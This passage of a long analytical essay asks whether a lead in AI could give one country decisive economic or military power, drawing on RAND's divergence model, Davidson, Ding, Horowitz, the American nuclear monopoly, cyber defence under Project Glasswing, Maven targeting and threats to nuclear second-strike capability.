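Suppose both economies have enough hardware, so $\tau$ drops out. The technology gap grows if learning from use adds more to it than imitation takes away, that is, if $\beta z > -\lambda_x x$. The deployment gap grows if $\rho x > -\lambda_z z$. Dividing each condition by $x$ gives the range of $z/x$ in which both gaps grow at once.

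$$\frac{-\lambda_x}{\beta} < \frac{z}{x} < \frac{\rho}{-\lambda_z}$$

Such a range exists only if the left side is smaller than the right, which is the same as

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x \lambda_z$$

Both lambdas are negative here, so their product is positive. If the condition holds, any lead in both technology and deployment eventually grows, however small; otherwise, any lead eventually shrinks.

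For example, an economy that is 10% ahead in both technology and deployment is 21% richer. If both lambdas are −0.2 and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the product of the lambdas (0.04) is larger than the product of $\beta$ and $\rho$ (0.01), so the gaps shrink. They shrink by about a tenth each year, and after ten years the leader is 7% richer.

If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gaps double every year. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio. The leader is 1.5 times as rich as the follower after one year, 4.7 times after three and over 500 times after five. The technology doesn't have to improve itself for this to happen, and the follower still copies at the same rate as in the first example.

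Self-improving technology has the same effect more directly. If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh imitation, $\lambda_x$ is positive and the technology gap widens by itself. In RAND's model, any positive $\lambda_x$ eventually leads to divergence, regardless of the other parameters.

### How a shortage of hardware can protect the leader

In the example where the gaps double every year, the leader's labour, counting its AI systems, grows to about 23 times the follower's within five years. A real economy would probably run out of chips before that. When hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so $h$ replaces $z$ in the equation for technology. This slows the leader down. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, run more AI, learn from that, and earn more. Sytsma calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop. If capital adjusts quickly,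 the gaps keep widening when

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

With all lambdas at −0.2, $\beta$ at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows, but much more slowly than when hardware is plentiful. A leader that is 10% ahead in technology and hardware takes about 19 years to become a hundred times as rich, rather than four and a half.

The loop also needs heavy investment. In this example, the lead shrinks if $\mu$ is below about 0.036, which means investing 3.6% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure by RAND's rough conversion. RAND's full range runs from 0.3% of GDP, close to what the world spent on cloud computing in 2025, to a wartime effort of 10%.

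Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the growth of the income gap. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment can't prevent that growth, because the gaps in technology and deployment widen anyway.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. For each run, Sytsma recorded whether it was the kind in which gaps close or widen, and whether the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A gap that large requires the leader's economy to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's for two decades.

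| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, under 100-fold after 20 years | 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
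| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start barely changed how often the gaps closed, because that depends on the feedbacks rather than where the leader starts. But it made a hundredfold gap more common, because the leader started closer to one.

The middle group shows how broad RAND's definition is. The lead in these runs was self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. The follower's government might not notice that it was in trouble.

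Technology improved itself in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware-reinvestment loop accounted for 80 of the other 82 runs, and learning from use with plentiful hardware for two. Leaders that started with plentiful hardware usually ran short of it as they used more AI. According to a shorter essay on the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

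Sytsma reran these cases and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. This table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Response | Strength | Self-improving technology | No self-improving technology |
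|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped the follower. With self-improving technology, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began when the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that an early response matters more than a forceful one. That conclusion seems too general, because without self-improving technology, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. The last column also comes from only about 80 runs.

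The model doesn't show how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chip supply. The follower would need to control something the leader can't replace, such as a material or a machine.

### What the percentages depend on

The table's percentages, which run from 39% to 62%, are shares of the combinations of values that Sytsma chose to sample, not probabilities of economic dominance. Every value within a range was equally likely. The range for $\lambda_x$ went from −0.3 to 0.5, so the choice of range alone meant that technology improved itself ($\lambda_x > 0$) in about 62.5% of runs.

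A reader who disagrees with that share can adjust the result. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-improving technology, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so reached one, or about 5%. Someone who gives self-improving technology a 10% chance but accepts the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of 51%. The model's main result depends mostly on an assumption about automated AI research, which is the part economists know least about.

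Sytsma calculates the upper limit of 0.5 from a growth rate and three assumptions. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after rivals imitate it.

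$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

Nobody has measured the share that survives imitation. If it were 5% instead of 25%, the result would be about 0.1.

This number also doesn't justify the growth that the model assumes. A leader that is faster by a fixed amount adds about 0.53 to the technology gap each year, whatever the size of the gap. But a $\lambda_x$ of 0.53 makes the gap grow in proportion to its size, so every gain makes the next one larger. The two yearly increases are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A one-time speed-up justifies only steady growth in the gap, because proportional growth requires research that keeps accelerating.

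The head starts are also larger than they sound. In the model, a 24-month head start means that the leader's advantages keep growing for two years, not that a technology arrives two years early. With average values, the leader's technology and its deployment each grow to 2.7 times the follower's in that time, before any feedback. Once capital has adjusted, the leader is already about seven times as rich as the follower.

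The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Until it can, a lead in AI should be worth less. At Anthropic, for example, the amount of code has risen eightfold, while the rate of progress has only about doubled. Even with complete replacement, a lead in deployment is worth little at first. If AI does a tenth as much work as people do, doubling the amount of AI raises an economy's total labour by only 9%. In Sytsma's version of the model where AI replaces people only partly, the lead can still become self-reinforcing, but the value of a lead in deployment depends on how much AI each economy already uses.

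The model also assumes that imitation stays equally strong however far ahead the leader gets. But a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income has far more to copy than one that is nearly level, so imitation might well get stronger as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that this would make divergence rarer, and that any gap that did widen would eventually stop at some large but finite size. The model leaves out alliances and trade in goods as well.

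### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Trade is central to Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). The essay starts from the idea that if AI could do all work, including physical work with robots, an economy could turn its output into more workers. Those workers would produce more output, so growth could get faster and faster.

Under ordinary growth, two countries that both grow by 3% a year keep the same relative size. In Davidson's simplest case, a country's growth rate is instead proportional to its output. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and starts out growing by 6% a year, while another has 40% and starts out growing by 4%. The first country's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so growth must slow at some point, but by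 then the second country may be economically insignificant.

This calculation assumes that each country grows alone. Countries that trade grow more like one large economy, so if the United States has a quarter of world output, the countries producing the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks AI could raise the United States above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

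No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a leader could accept the loss of output from separating its economy from others, especially if it did so gradually. An economy that doubles every year would soon make up even a large loss.

Davidson is much less sure that the leader could stop other countries from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to manufacturers abroad. If they sold to German manufacturers, for example, German workers would build robots with American AI in Germany, and the next generation of robots would start out there too. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make American companies richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading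 country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

One critic, discussing the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks copying the leader's products would be too slow. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, human engineers abroad would still need months to take a new product apart and work out how it was made. In six months, the leader would make as much progress as it would have made in 50 years at the old pace.

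Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier has the same task as an inventor, with extra clues. The two were imagining different situations. The critic agreed that copying could nearly keep up if both countries had equally good AI, and Davidson agreed that it might not if the follower's AI was six months behind during a very rapid advance. They still disagreed about what would follow. Davidson thinks software progress may slow before the leader has rebuilt its industry, which would give followers years to catch up. The critic expects factories and robots to multiply so fast that the leader has more than half of the world's useful output before then.

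Whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world depends on the same question. Davidson estimates that a company that bought $1 trillion of equipment would have to double it every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else has. In the essay, he thought growth that fast was unlikely right after AI became able to do all human work, and guessed that equipment would double about once a year. He later judged it more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

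A country that got far ahead might also make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. But if countries took shares in proportion to their economies, this would only preserve an existing lead.

### Why inventors have often gained less than users

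Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the country that uses a technology most widely gains more than the one that invents it. His 2024 book is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and are useful in most industries. His theory is about diffusion within a country, from firm to firm and industry to industry, while RAND's $\lambda_x$ describes diffusion from one country to another.

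*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses historical cases from Ding's book. In the late 19th century, Germany had the best chemists and made the most famous breakthroughs, but the United States gained more because its firms used machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and its productivity surged in the 1990s.

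Ding attributes such differences mainly to training. A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but adapting it to each industry takes thousands of ordinary engineers. Britain trained them through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes during the first Industrial Revolution, and American universities later trained them through computer science degrees. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI across industries because it has more people with the right software skills and its businesses adopt such technology more readily. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he repeated his view that the spread of a technology matters more than breakthrough inventions.

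Not all the reviewers were convinced by the Japanese case. David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and refused to make needed reforms. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American income per person to match the size of the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that a slow spread of computers stopped it.

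Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, says the theory is hard to use in advance. A general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity, and until then nobody can be sure which technologies qualify. Ding points to researchers who try to identify them early by counting the fields whose patents mention a given technology.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI could be an exception because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. This is probably the most important question about applying Ding's history to AI. If firms need skilled people to redesign their work around AI, as they did with electricity and computers, AI will take years to spread and its spread will depend on training. If AI systems can do that redesign themselves, a country could spread AI as fast as it could get the chips to run it, and RAND's model would be a better guide than 19th-century history.

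In one of Ding's cases, Germany was ahead in chemistry but behind in using it. RAND's simulations leave out this possibility, since Sytsma's leader never starts out behind in technology, deployment or hardware, but RAND's equations can handle it. Suppose one country is 10% ahead in technology and another is 20% ahead in deployment, with plentiful hardware, both lambdas at −0.2, and $\beta$ and $\rho$ at 0.9. The country that uses more AI learns faster, and within eight months it also leads in technology. Strong feedback therefore doesn't always favour the first mover. In the shorter essay on the model, Sytsma suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

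### Which feedbacks are visible in late 2026

Reinvestment is the easiest feedback to see, at least in companies. Anthropic's revenue has surged, and it is renting a competitor's data centers. The evidence for countries is less direct. The American share of new AI computing power has been rising, so the hardware gap with China has been growing. The $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this year is between 2% and 3% of American GDP. That is a little below the 3.6% at which the loop sustains itself in the example above, and the example assumes very strong learning from use. Much of the money also comes from older businesses such as advertising, so it is not yet a return on AI.

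There is less evidence that using more AI improves a country's technology. Chinese developers have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic and much less hardware, yet their models have stayed within months of the American ones. If $\beta$ were large, the growing hardware gap should have widened the American lead in models. A developer may learn from its customers, but selling AI also helps followers, who can train on its models' answers. RAND's model has no term for this because it treats the leader's sales and the follower's imitation as unrelated.

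Anthropic has self-improving technology, if METR is right that AI caused most of the company's recent acceleration. But $\lambda_x$ concerns the gap between two countries, and a follower that gets the same speed-up a few months later can keep that gap from growing. Moonshot AI's models improved faster in the autumn than earlier trends suggested, which is some evidence that followers are speeding up too.

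National productivity figures will probably be among the last to show the economic effects of a lead in AI. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came in the following decade. Weak figures today would therefore be poor evidence of how much AI will eventually add. Strong growth in one country would not establish a decisive economic advantage either, because that requires the gap between countries to keep widening. A better early sign of such an advantage would be a leader whose models pull further ahead as its customers and data centers multiply, even though its rivals can still buy or copy its technology.

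## Turning a lead in AI into military power

Economic growth takes years to become military strength, but a government can also use its companies' AI models directly in war. To do this, its armed forces have to get access to the models, connect them to their own data and weapons, change how they fight, train people, and build and test new equipment. A country that is behind in AI but faster at these steps can still have the stronger military.

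### From a model to a military advantage

Suppose a company's new model is the best in the world at recognising military vehicles in satellite photographs. The army can't use it over the internet, because the photographs are secret. The army needs a contract with the company and its own chips to run the model. Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that American defence agencies had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important tasks, partly because the agencies lacked the computing infrastructure.

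Engineers then have to connect the model to the satellites and to the systems commanders use to give orders. The army needs doctrine (official principles for how to fight) so that commanders know what to do when targets appear much faster than before. Analysts have to learn when the model is likely to be wrong. Testers have to check that it still works when an enemy jams the sensors or plants decoys, which few commercial customers worry about.

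If the leader takes three years to turn an AI advance into a military capability, and a follower six months behind in AI takes two, the follower's army will have the capability six months before the leader's.

New hardware takes even longer. The United States started building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. A lead of a few months in AI is therefore most useful where the sensors, weapons and trained staff are already in place and the military only has to install a better model.

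The 1991 Gulf War is a common example of how decisive a technological lead can be. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers would get through decades of weapons research in that time. But the coalition won with weapons it had already built and people it had trained to use them, not with designs alone. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up production too, in which case the leader would need to be ahead in robots and factories as well as in AI.

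### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argued that a country's gains from a new way of fighting depend on whether it can afford the technology and whether its armed forces can make the necessary changes in recruitment, training and operations. This is known as adoption-capacity theory.

If an innovation is expensive but fits the way armies already work, rich countries gain most from it. If it is cheap but requires an army to reorganise, a newer or less powerful force may overtake the established ones. An innovation that is both cheap and easy to adopt spreads quickly, so being first brings little advantage. One that is expensive and requires reorganisation can give the few countries that master it an advantage for decades.

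The aircraft carrier was of this last kind. Britain's navy invented it in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it wanted the planes mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack by itself. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. In 1940, Germany defeated France and Britain with tanks, radios and aircraft that all three countries had, because only the German army had worked out how to use them together.

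A weakness of the theory is that organisational capacity is hard to measure before an army has tried to adopt something. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Critics argued in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. The American armed forces are both old and large, so by either measure they are likely to find disruptive uses of AI hard to adopt.

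Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. If armies mostly use the same AI as businesses, it will spread fast, because companies everywhere have reason to copy it, and first movers will gain little. If the most important uses are purely military, such as coordinating a whole battle at machine speed, rivals will find them much harder to copy. Stealth aircraft, which have no civilian use, have been unusually difficult to imitate.

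Horowitz's first scenario is closer to what has happened with the models themselves. Private companies make the best ones, and anyone can download others that are only months behind. He also expected running a trained AI to take far less computing power than training it, which would help poorer armies. That is less reassuring now that running a single copy of a large open model can take dozens of advanced chips.

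The organisational half of the theory has held up better. Horowitz thought that armies would easily adopt programs that analyse drone video, since these help analysts without threatening anybody's career. He expected much more resistance to AI that replaces high-status jobs such as flying fighter jets. The US Navy had already chosen a drone that refuels piloted aircraft over an armed one.

A country can also be the first to put a technology to military use but lack the industry to exploit it. According to *Engines of Power*, which compares AI with electricity, Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Britain gained more from military electrification because Russia's electrical industry was too weak.

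### What one new option is worth

Even a weapon that only one side has may be worth less than it seems, because the other side adapts. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has an extra move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. If both play as well as possible, that player's chance of winning (counting a draw as half a win) rises only from 50% to 55.6%.

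The opponent now plays scissors in four rounds out of nine instead of three, to guard against dynamite. The player with dynamite responds by playing rock more often, and uses dynamite in only a third of rounds. Dynamite helps mainly by forcing the opponent into a worse strategy.

In larger games, the advantage can be even smaller. Suppose each side has 11 ordinary moves, each of which beats one of the opponent's moves and loses to another. By Lohn's formula, a new move that beats four of the opponent's moves, draws with six and loses to one raises the chance of winning to 50.7%.

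Real wars are not symmetrical games with fixed rules, so these percentages don't measure the value of any actual weapon. The model is still useful for thinking about counters. If dynamite beat everything, its owner would win every round. So whether an opponent can counter a new AI capability matters more than how many things the capability can do.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949.

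For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg counted two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. The military stored them in pieces, and it took 39 men over two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

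The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan, though historians still argue about how much they hastened its surrender. The bomb gave it much less leverage over the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift kept the city supplied.

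The monopoly probably had some value. It may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, and it let the United States send most of its soldiers home while still promising to defend Western Europe. But it did not let American leaders dictate terms. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that they also had political and moral reasons not to attack. They doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear strike and did not want to start another war.

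Spies shortened the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium, and a country that stole an AI model's weights would likewise still need chips to run the model.

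American officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than two months after that estimate.

The analogy between AI and the atomic bomb fails in several ways, some of which make an AI lead look more useful. The United States could make bombs only as fast as it could produce plutonium and uranium, while a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model almost at once. An AI model could also help with many parts of a war, or design the next weapon. In 1945 the American government owned every bomb, but today companies own the best models and sell access to them, sometimes to customers in rival countries.

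An AI lead is also harder to use as a threat than the atomic bomb was. Everyone knew what the bomb could do after Hiroshima, but a country that reveals a secret way into its rival's networks gives the rival a chance to close it. And today's AI leader faces opponents that already have nuclear weapons.

### Cyber operations after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its lead in hacking mainly for defence. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which the organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find and repair flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at that point.

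That last figure shows why finding flaws quickly was not enough. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. It took 16 weeks until anyone could download a model able to complete AISI's simulated network attack. If developers repaired 5% of the remaining flaws each week, 44% would remain after that time. At 15% a week, only 7% would be left.

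The partners had a true monopoly for only 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's safeguards limited what ordinary customers could do with that model, so attackers did not immediately get everything the defenders had. The defenders' advantage lasted even longer on difficult targets. Kimi K3, the first open model to complete the network attack, could not carry out the most serious attacks in ExploitBench.

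A repair also lasts longer than the lead that made it possible. If Google fixed a flaw in April, a rival's model could not use it against an updated browser in July. Offensive uses of a lead don't last as long, because a secret flaw loses its value once somebody else finds and repairs it. However, attackers can study a repair to learn what the flaw was, which makes users who are slow to update more vulnerable.

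Defence therefore probably gained in the partners' own products, but whether it gained elsewhere is much less clear. Organisations outside the project had to wait for fixes, and some, such as Hugging Face in July, could not use the best models even in an emergency.

Project Glasswing may have done little to increase American military power relative to that of rivals. Fixing a flaw in a browser protects Chinese users as well as American ones, and it may close a route that American intelligence agencies were using. To gain an offensive advantage, the government would have had to keep flaws secret and leave its own companies exposed to them. American agencies may have kept other flaws secret, but outsiders cannot know how many.

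### Maven in the war on Iran

The American armed forces started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, as Horowitz described. It grew into a system, built by Palantir, that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

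An army that strikes at least 1,000 targets in 24 hours strikes at least one every 86 seconds on average. If an officer spent half an hour checking each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army that wants to strike faster has to employ more people to check targets, spend less time on each one, or trust the machine's targets without checking them.

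One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly used Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he doesn't know whether Claude played any part in the strike.

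It is therefore too early to say that AI caused the deaths. But if the intelligence was out of date, a better model might not have prevented them, because a model can identify a building correctly and still fail to detect that its use has changed since the last report. More recent photographs or a telephone call might have helped more than a better model.

People also check a machine's advice less carefully than they should. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article by Horowitz, describes an experiment in which people monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than people without the aid. They missed events it failed to report, and followed its advice even when that advice contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments.

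Horowitz thinks armies tend to trust a new technology too much at first and then, after accidents, too little. In the American Civil War, Union generals gave up an advantage by keeping familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A country that gets a military AI system first is also the first to make these mistakes, and its rivals can learn by watching.

Maven still supports the view that a lead in AI can make a military act faster. But the preparation took years, since the project was almost nine years old when the war began. Maven also worked with satellites, aircraft and missiles that the United States already owned, so another country could obtain a model as good as Claude and still be unable to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

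### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger country can do to a weaker one that has them. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on the matters its leaders care about most. Russia's power to resist depends on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that could take that capability away from its rivals would have far more power than any AI lead has brought so far.

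Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. In his view, better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) relies on less exotic technology. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s.

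**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find because the ocean is vast, radar hardly penetrates water, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI could help by combining faint signals from satellites, underwater sensors and drones. But an attacker would need an enormous number of sensors, some of them in waters that the defender controls, and the defender could jam the sensors or use decoys. The United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow straits, but never well enough to destroy them all at once. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

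**Mobile launchers** on land are easier to find, because armies already have large collections of pictures to train AI on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to search. The defender's best responses are often simple, such as hiding launchers under nets, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. Even after the attacker finds a launcher, it may move before a missile arrives.

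**Command systems** may be the most uncertain case, because AI has already become very good at hacking. An attacker might be able to delay the order to retaliate. But nuclear powers use several separate networks and bury some command posts 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that says what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The attacker also could not test its methods on the real networks, since the defender might mistake a test for the start of a war.

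**Missile defence** has to stop almost every weapon that survives the first attack. Aschenbrenner points to Israel and its allies, who intercepted about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones that Iran launched in 2024. With nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% could have destroyed several cities. Attackers can also send cheap decoys along with real warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

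Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses a spending race. The defender would win if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two cost the same.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and office work made up roughly half to two thirds of spending, and production made up the rest. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production, which Pimpale expects. A follower whose AI was six months behind would soon get the same savings on its missiles.

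An attacker also has to succeed at nearly everything at once. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. A single submarine that survives can carry as many as 200 warheads. The political scientist James Fearon also argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the task is too complex, that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender has too many ways to respond.

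Many academics think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is pointless if the other 10% can still devastate the attacker, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that assumption, AI could make nuclear threats more credible without ever making a disarming attack safe.

The arguments that AI won't undermine nuclear retaliation are strongest if AI advances slowly enough for defenders to react. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons only buy time, and that a country without comparable AI will not improve its defences fast enough. This worry is reasonable because procurement is slow. A country can't replace its submarines in a year, but it can disperse launchers and build decoys much sooner. The leading country's armed forces would also need time to adopt the new technology, and its president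 would have to risk the country on an untested plan.

Software probably poses the greatest danger of surprise. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could start preparing, but they might not notice that the leader had found a much better way to analyse the data it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks the leader could then, for a time, know where its rival's weapons are without the rival realising it.

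Nuclear powers may respond to this possibility even if it never happens. They can build more warheads, let local commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as they detect an attack, all of which make an accidental war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries may disagree about which is stronger.

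Beliefs about first-mover advantage had a similar effect in exercises that RAND ran for American policy experts. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), and an American company then says it has built it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage was real.

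## How large a lead would have to be to be decisive

A lead in AI is decisive if it lasts longer than the leader takes to turn it into power, or if it widens during that time.

### Comparing a lead with the time it takes to use

Suppose a country reaches a new level of AI in January and its rival reaches the same level in July. If the leader wants to break into the rival's networks, it needs only software and trained staff, and might be ready by April, three months before the rival has AI good enough to find and repair the same flaws. If the leader instead wants a new kind of weapon that takes two years to design, test and build, the rival will have had the same level of AI for 18 months by the time the weapon is ready.

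The rival also needs time to respond. Let $L$ be the lag, $C$ the leader's conversion time, and $D$ the time the follower needs to prepare a defence once it has the same AI. The leader is ready before the defence is if

$$C < L + D$$

With a lag ($L$) of six months and a weapon that takes 24 months ($C$), the leader has the weapon before the follower has a defence if the time needed to build that defence ($D$) is more than 18 months. If the defence takes a year, it is ready six months before the weapon. Comparing $C$ with $L$ alone is a strict test, because it assumes that the follower can defend itself as soon as it catches up. But a follower that sees the weapon coming can start on a defence before it has caught up, which shortens $D$.

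A widening lead can make up for a slow conversion. Suppose the leader's AI improves so much in the first six months that the remaining 18 months of work on the weapon take only three, so the weapon is ready after nine months. If the follower stays six months behind, it will have had only three months to work on a defence by then, and it won't get the same speed-up until month 12. But factories and test ranges would have to speed up as much as designers, which is much harder to believe than faster design.

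### Bostrom's argument from fast progress

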